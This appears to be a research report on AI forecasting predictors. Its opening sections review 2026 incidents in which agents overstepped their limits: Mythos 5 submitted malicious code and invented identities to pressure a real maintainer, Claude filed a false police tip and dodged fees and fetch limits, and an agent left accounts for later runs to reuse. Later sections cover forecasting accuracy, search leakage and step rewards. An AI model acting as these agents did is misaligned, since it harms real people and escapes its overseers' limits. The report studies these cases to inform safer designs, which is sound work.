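The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported the most thoroughly studied case. In July 2026 it asked AI agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the goal as retrieving a protected piece of data called the "flag". AISI had left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

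According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

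AISI concluded that the agents took these actions to complete the task. The score depended on solving the challenge, so a successful attack could have raised it, but the most serious attempts failed. The evaluation measured the model without training it, so the score did not reinforce these actions, and whatever made Mythos 5 willing to deceive a stranger to complete its task was present before the test began.

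The set-up made matters worse. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the challenge. Nobody had told the agents not to manipulate people or use the open internet in this way. But in some runs the agent did so even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Those runs are the most relevant to unscored actions, because the agent could have earned the same score by a permitted route. The two routes still weren't clearly equivalent, since the permitted one may have been harder for the agent.

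One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. LawZero wants its predictor to keep no memory between queries, but an open internet connection could let it store information in this way and retrieve it later.

Similar motives appeared in earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic assessed those incidents and found that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". The harm came from how they pursued the task, and they showed no sign of a separate goal.

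### Right answers, wrong actions

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack by restarting the model from just before it submitted the malicious code. They gave it a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator without internet access produced the results of the model's tool calls.

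With about four added details, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 details. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. This finding depends partly on the wording of the question, since the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

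Training can make a predictor's answers about harm accurate without changing its actions, because the actions come from a different part of its training. Accurate answers help only if something checks them before each tool call, as the Scientist AI scaffold is supposed to do. A scaffold that asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was simulated, and followed its answer, would have blocked many of these attacks once there was plenty of evidence. It would have allowed more of them when the model had less evidence and wrongly answered that the maintainer was simulated.

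Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from a configuration file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although a human using such an assistant would have the same file. Honest confusion would probably produce some errors in the other direction. The researchers call the pattern motivated reasoning. A strictly proper loss would penalise these wrong answers if the training questions included enough situations like this one.

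Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs where models attacked contained explicit reasoning about real harm. That looks more like indifference to the people affected than a wish to hurt them, though the harm to the maintainer would have been the same either way.

### Forms sent to real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers more ordinary behaviour than attacks on software projects. The company grouped the unintended actions into four kinds: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

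Getting past a fee or a fetching limit is much like the false registration at the members' database. A final-answer loss would likewise reinforce it if it improved a forecast. Anthropic describes most of the reported behaviour as persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case, a false tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form saying that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and was not forwarded to investigators.

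Fortune mentions no scoring rule, so it is unclear whether sending the form helped a score. Sending it may have helped if completed tasks were counted, but it added nothing if a filled-in form was enough. Either way, a reward for finishing the task would not have depended on whether the tip was true. In a separate case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting. This is the closest of the incidents to an unscored side effect, because sending those forms went beyond the task. Training on completed tasks could easily have taught the model to submit every form it filled in.

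The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, more than eleven weeks after the model sent it. Methods that penalise a model after each violation, such as Overman and Bayati's, would have had nothing to act on in the meantime.

### Bengio's explanation

*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 11 September 2026) offers hypotheses about where such behaviour comes from. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and they reproduce those goals along with the patterns in the text. Developers then train the models by trial and error, rewarding them for reasoning their way to answers that someone can check, for completing tasks with tools, and for behaving in ways that human raters, or AI systems that predict those raters' judgements, approve of.

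After training, such a system behaves as if the rewards were still coming. Bengio stresses that he is describing a mechanism and making no claim about consciousness. He adds that staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it help with almost any goal, so a system may do these things without being asked. He expects the behaviour to become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them.

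Imitation and reward-seeking should produce different patterns in unscored calls. Imitated behavior can appear in any call, whether or not it helps. A system that seeks rewards should concentrate on calls that help with its goal and have no particular use for the rest, unless it has learned a goal that extends past the current question. The UK attacks and the workarounds look mostly like reward-seeking, while protecting another model against a user's instructions looks more like imitation.

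The explanation also fits Bengio's confidence in the Scientist AI predictor, whose training is meant to avoid both imitating people's goals and rewarding results in the world. He can therefore expect today's assistants to have bad habits and a predictor trained his way to have few. Forecasters like AlphaBet fall in between, because they learn to search by trial and error and developers generally build them from existing language models.

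### From assistants to predictors

The models in these incidents are assistants trained with many rewards, not predictors trained on a strictly proper loss. This difference makes the incidents weaker evidence about such predictors in some ways and stronger evidence in others.

A strictly proper loss should reduce the pressure to break rules when a task is hard. In the UK test, an agent that didn't solve the challenge got no credit, even if it admitted failing. A predictor that can't find the answer to a yes/no question can report 0.5, and can use any legitimate evidence it finds to improve on that.

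Some training methods undo part of this advantage. Group relative policy optimization, which is used to train many tool-using models, can divide each score's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts tie and one does better, that one receives a credit of √7, or about 2.65, however small its lead. An attempt that gains 0.01 nats by evading a fee is then reinforced as strongly as one that solves a challenge the other seven failed.

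Assistants also receive training that discourages harm, and Anthropic found evidence that this training can substantially reduce cheating. A forecaster built from an assistant keeps some of that caution at first, but further training on accuracy alone does nothing to maintain it. The ReTool model's failure to follow its prompt is a mild example of how behaviour can weaken when it isn't rewarded. A forecaster built from a model without such training would start with less caution.

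The rates don't apply to AI predictors. AISI's agents were working on hacking problems with their filters off, so a rate of ten runs in 122 is little evidence of how a system that estimates bridge failures would behave. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own cybersecurity incidents unlikely in ordinary use.

When developers build a predictor from an existing assistant, the evidence suggests that its unscored tool calls are more likely to reflect habits from earlier training than to be idle, because several experiments found that such habits persisted after the rewards that formed them were removed. The evidence is much weaker on whether those habits will be harmful when harm doesn't help with a task, since most of the documented harm did. For predictors trained from scratch, the question is still open.

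### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would vary only a model's history. Researchers could take one language model at three stages: after it has learned only to imitate text, after ordinary training as an assistant, and after extra training on environments that reward cheating, like Anthropic's 80. They would then train all three on log loss alone, using identical tools and questions with settled outcomes, until their losses on unseen questions matched. A small predictor trained from scratch on LawZero's objective could be a fourth starting point.

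The tools would include pairs of calls that are equally useful for forecasting. For instance, two copies of an archive could be equally fast and complete, but one would open with an ordinary login and the other only with a false name. The loss would be the same for either choice, and the researchers could count how often each model chooses the deceptive one. In another set of questions, the false name would open a better archive, as with the members' database. Comparing the two sets would help distinguish deception out of habit from deception for the sake of accuracy.

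If unscored calls are idle, all the models, whatever their history, should end up choosing the false name about equally often when the archives are the same. If habits carry over, the model that learned to cheat should choose the false name more often than the ordinary assistant, and the difference should persist as training continues.

Harmful calls may be rare, so the test would need to be large. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 questions per model at the usual standards of statistical significance and power. Each starting point would also need several separate training runs, because testing one trained model, even on thousands of questions, shows only how that model turned out.

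The experiment needs models that don't realise they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised simulations too often, and they suspect that Opus 5.5 behaved better partly because it was more aware that it might be under evaluation. Real software on an isolated machine, with planted files and accounts, would be more convincing than tool results written by another language model. The researchers could also compare runs in which a model's reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. If, in the runs without such mentions, the cheating-trained model still chose the false name more often than the other models at the same forecasting loss, then training on accuracy had not removed its old habits.

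## How much accuracy do restricted tools and step scoring cost?

Developers are more likely to adopt a safer arrangement if it forecasts nearly as well as an unrestricted predictor. Restricting tools limits the evidence a predictor can get, while scoring its calls changes which evidence it looks for. Researchers have measured how much accuracy predictors lose on real forecasting questions when their tools are restricted. The most detailed measurement of how scoring calls affects accuracy comes from small artificial tasks.

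### Forecasting with and without tools

*Forecast-Dojo* tested 12 language models on 230 events, at several dates for each event. Each model forecast once without tools and once with a dated news archive and sandboxed Python. The setup with tools is close to the restricted arrangement of a frozen archive and isolated code. The Brier losses below are summed over all possible answers. The log scores are relative to the prediction market's, so a negative number means the model did worse than the market.

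| Model | Brier loss, no tools | Brier loss, tools | Log score, no tools | Log score, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 | −0.422 | −0.138 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 | −0.603 | −0.186 |
| GLM-5 | 0.731 | 0.625 | −0.686 | −0.372 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 | −0.991 | −0.464 |

Tools lowered the Brier loss of all 12 models, by between 0.096 and 0.197. The market's loss was 0.498, lower than any model's even with tools. GLM-5 with tools did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, did without them. Removing tools would therefore make predictions much less accurate. The gain from tools is probably larger than it would be on arbitrary questions, because the benchmark included only events that its archive covered well. The benchmark also didn't test search and Python separately, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a predictor with only a calculator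 would lose.

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave forecasting models stored search results instead of letting them search. While 150 prediction-market questions were open, a separate language model planned queries every two days, and the researchers stored what four commercial search services returned. With one service's results, four forecasting models had Brier losses between 0.217 and 0.244 on a yes/no scale, compared with 0.176 for the market. Without any evidence, their losses were between 0.258 and 0.300, all worse than a constant answer of 0.5.

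Other studies also found that search improves accuracy. In *Hindcast* (2026), retrieval lowered the Brier loss of eight of nine models, by as much as 23%. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues ran their system on prediction markets that were still open. On the 64 that closed within two weeks, its loss was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The sample is small, and markets that close so soon probably depend more than most on recent news.

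### Why live search can look better than it is

None of these results compares a frozen collection with live search on the same questions. Researchers can't easily make that comparison with past questions, because today's web contains the answers.

A date filter can limit a search to pages published before the forecast date, but a page may keep its old date after its content changes. For instance, a match preview may become a report of the result. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 41% of them, at least one page directly revealed the answer. Some leaks came from wrong dates, links to related stories, and omissions that hinted at the answer.

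Even unchanged pages can leak information through their ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "wuhan" restricted to articles from before the COVID-19 pandemic. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only later.

Tao and colleagues measured the effect of leaked information by repeating their queries for 60 questions after the outcomes were known. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier loss of 0.224 with the results that one service had originally returned. Its loss was 0.137 with date-filtered results that the same service returned afterwards, and 0.080 with those from another service. A researcher who mistook 0.137 for the loss with live search would conclude that freezing the collection raises the loss by 0.087, when the difference came from leaked information.

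Better filtering reduces leaks but doesn't stop all of them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a date filter with a language model that looks for leaks, date limits on other tools, and a block on sites that publish outcomes. When Alur and colleagues checked a similar leak detector by hand, it had caught 16 of 25 leaks. They estimated that only 1.65% of their search results leaked, and removing everything the detector flagged raised their system's loss only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. On the different tasks in *TEMPO* (2026), retrieval with a strict date filter often increased leakage. A drop in accuracy under stricter limits may therefore come from removing leaked answers rather than useful information. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) uses such drops to estimate how much of a model's earlier accuracy came from contamination.

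Leakage through training data has the opposite effect on the comparison. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a model trained after the forecast date may have learned about the outcome even if the question never appeared in its training data. The model then scores too well without tools, so tools look less useful than they are. *Forecast-Dojo* and *ForecastGym* reduce this problem by testing models on events that happened after the models were trained or released.

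### What a frozen collection misses

A collection becomes less useful as it ages. *FutureSim* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with a news collection that grew every day and with one that stopped updating on the first day. With the collection that stopped updating, the model kept growing more confident without new evidence, and its forecasts eventually became worse than the study's reference forecast. In *Forecast-Dojo*, where the archive grew with each forecast date, the average loss with tools fell from 0.670 early in an event's life to 0.606 near its end, while the loss without tools stayed near 0.769. Making a new copy of the collection each night would keep most of this benefit.

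Search coverage may matter more than a few hours' delay. Tao and colleagues used a language model to diagnose the forecasts that trailed the market most. In its diagnoses, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. Often another search service had returned the missing fact, or no search had been run for it. Some facts were only in sales trackers or data dashboards. One album opened with 61,000 first-week units, but every search service had returned projections of at most 46,000, while the market had given a 99% chance of more than 50,000.

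Changing the search service moved one model's loss by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of the four models differed by only 0.027. A developer could therefore lose more accuracy by copying the wrong sources than by choosing a slightly weaker model.

### When the best first query looks useless

Scoring each call can reduce accuracy by discouraging calls that help only later. Suppose a bridge has a 0.5 chance of failing and two laboratories have tested its steel. One laboratory has a sound instrument, and its verdict is right 95% of the time. The other's instrument is broken, so its verdict is right only 50% of the time. The predictor doesn't know which laboratory has the sound instrument, but it can check a calibration register. It has time for two calls.

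| Calls | Expected log loss after the first | Expected log loss after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Either laboratory, then the other laboratory or the register | 0.588 | 0.446 |
| The register, then the sound laboratory | 0.693 | 0.199 |

The optimal plan starts by reading the register, although that step alone leaves the forecast at 0.5 and so has no value on its own. A short-sighted rule would start with a laboratory because that lowers the loss immediately, but the loss could then not fall below 0.446.

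A planner finds the optimal plan by working backwards, a method called Bayesian dynamic programming. For every result the first call might return, it works out the best second call and the resulting forecast, then chooses the first call with the best average outcome. The short-sighted rule, known as the knowledge gradient, instead values each call as if the predictor had to answer immediately afterwards.

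### What each reward taught

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) tests which of these strategies a model learns from different rewards. The paper uses "agentic in-context learning" to mean that a model with fixed weights chooses actions and adapts to the results. In its tasks, one of four answers is correct and the model has six tools. One tool noisily indicates which pair contains the correct answer. Two others each distinguish between the answers in one pair, and the rest are weaker or useless. The prompt lists every tool's reliability and cost, and the tasks are small enough for the researchers to calculate the optimal plan exactly.

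The outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a small deduction for the resources the calls use. It is not a strictly proper loss, because the model gives an answer without a probability, but apart from that deduction it does not score the calls themselves. The one-step process reward scores each call by how much closer its result seems to bring the model to a confident answer, after allowing for the resources used. It gives a call no credit for later progress.

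Wu, Wang and Yao then measured how far each trained model's action probabilities were from those of the two strategies. A distance of 0 means identical probabilities, and 1 means no overlap.

| Training signal | Distance from the optimal plan | Distance from the one-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 0.043 | 0.182 |
| One-step process reward | 0.219 | 0.047 |
| Process reward designed to preserve the best actions | 0.046 | 0.184 |
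| Imitation of the optimal planner | 0.018 | 0.214 |

In 1,024 situations where the two strategies lead to different actions, the model trained on outcomes chose the optimal plan's action 88.7% of the time, and the model trained on one-step rewards chose it 11.4% of the time. The two models tracked the probabilities of the answers about equally well, so the one-step reward made the model choose worse calls without making it worse at interpreting their results.

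On a sample of 256 tasks, the optimal plan earned an average of 0.770 and the one-step rule earned 0.716, about 7% less. Giving each call more credit for later progress could remove most of the short-sightedness. When the process reward gave no such credit, the trained model agreed with the optimal plan in 6.9% of the 1,024 situations. Agreement rose to 49.0% when each further step's progress counted for 70% as much as the step before, and to 87.8% when it counted for 95% as much. In the bridge example, reading the register would earn nothing under one-step credit, but with full credit it would share in the whole reduction of about 0.49.

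The pattern also appeared in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which read descriptions of the tools in ordinary sentences and chose actions by letter. After training on outcomes, its distance was 0.131 from the optimal plan and 0.191 from the one-step rule. After training on one-step rewards, it was 0.268 from the optimal plan and 0.114 from the one-step rule. Each version was still closer to the same target when the descriptions used unfamiliar wording, and the version trained on outcomes then earned 0.641, compared with 0.602 for the version trained on one-step rewards. When the researchers swapped the descriptions between tools, every distance rose above 0.67, which suggests that the models had relied on the descriptions' meaning.

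This is good evidence that step rewards can train predictors to do short-sighted research, but the loss in accuracy may be larger or smaller in real forecasting. The prompts stated exactly how reliable each tool was, which no one knows for the open web. None of the tools had side effects, so the experiments measured how much step scoring can reduce accuracy but not whether it improves safety.

### Can step scores keep the best strategy?

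Training with the outcome reward produced a better research strategy than training with the one-step reward, but the outcome reward leaves individual calls almost unscored. A predictor would receive the same reward for getting into the calibration register under a false name as for reading it openly. The one-step reward has the same safety problem, because breaking into a laboratory's database also brings immediate progress.

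A judge of tool calls can consider their later effects. Under MONA, for example, an overseer who foresees what the register is for could approve reading it.

Wu, Wang and Yao also prove that a step reward is certain to preserve the best strategy when every action that is best under the step reward is also best under the outcome reward. This condition allows a small penalty for side effects, which doesn't reduce accuracy if it only breaks ties between calls that are equally good for the answer. The process reward they designed to preserve the best actions doesn't break these ties, because it shifts the value of every available action by the same amount.

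A penalty that deters the false registration at the members' database can't meet the condition, because the false registration leads to the better forecast. Better training can't restore the lost accuracy, so the developers would have to decide whether to accept a less accurate forecast.

Training a model to imitate optimal plans also scores every call, but without making the model short-sighted. This method matched the optimal plan most closely, and in the language experiment with unfamiliar wording it also earned the most, at 0.691. Developers could delete harmful calls from the plans before the model learns from them. They would first need to build a planner, which requires knowing how informative each source is, and outside artificial tasks they could only estimate this.

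### Fixed search routines

A scaffold could avoid training the choice of calls by running a search routine that its developers wrote in advance. Alur and colleagues tested something similar, in which the model wrote three queries before seeing any results. They compared this with adaptive search, in which each query can depend on earlier results. On past questions, their forecaster had a Brier loss of 0.1230 without search, 0.1174 with the three queries, and 0.1140 with adaptive search. The three queries gave about 62% of the improvement from adaptive search, but only 28% with a weaker search service. Part of adaptive search's advantage may come from running more searches, since it wasn't limited to three.

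*RAP* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods more fairly by allowing each 20 searches of the same collection of research papers. GPT-6 Sol had to judge whether a research topic's share of the papers in its field had risen or fallen, or which of three topics' shares had gained the most. Some questions were about the latest half-year, and others required a forecast for the next one.

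| Question | No search | Fixed queries | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest half-year, rise or fall | 52.3% | 69.8% | 72.6% |
| Latest half-year, largest gain | 39.6% | 58.4% | 56.7% |
| Next half-year, rise or fall | 53.1% | 51.5% | 52.7% |
| Next half-year, largest gain | 37.9% | 33.3% | 34.7% |

For the latest half-year, the fixed queries achieved 86% of adaptive search's improvement on one task and did slightly better than adaptive search on the other. For the next half-year, neither kind of search helped, so restricting search doesn't reduce accuracy on questions like these. Adaptive search raised another model's Brier loss on the rise-or-fall forecasts from 0.258 to 0.272.

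A routine can also be too limited. In *FutureSim*, a single retrieval query per question led to forecasts much worse than the reference. In the artificial tasks of Wu, Wang and Yao, even the best sequence of tools fixed in advance earned 0.683, less than the short-sighted rule.

In the bridge example, any two calls chosen in advance leave an expected loss of at least 0.446, because the routine can't use the register to decide which laboratory to consult. A routine that always makes all three calls reaches 0.199, and so does a two-call routine with a branch that reads the register and then consults whichever laboratory has the sound instrument. An auditor can read that branching rule before the routine runs. Developers can thus recover some of the lost accuracy by adding calls and branches to the scaffold, as long as they can foresee which results will matter.

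### A comparison that would decide it

To find out whether the safer arrangements can match the accuracy of the others, researchers would have to vary the tools, the choice of searches and the training signal separately. They could ask one model questions that are still open, so that no search can reveal the outcome. One version would follow a fixed search routine and another a routine with branches. Others would choose their own searches after training on final answers alone, on final answers with a small penalty for side effects, or on one-step rewards. Each version would get the same number of tool calls and would run once on a nightly copy of the sources and once on the live web.

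The researchers would compare each version's log loss once the outcomes were known, and count its side effects. Some of the questions should require a first search that only shows where to look next, because fixed routines and one-step rewards will probably do worst on those.

The test would also need many questions. In the study by Alur and colleagues, the Brier losses for three fixed queries and for adaptive search differed by only 0.0034. If the difference between two versions' losses on the same question has a standard deviation of 0.05, reliably detecting a gap of that size takes about 1,700 questions, more than three times the 498 they used.
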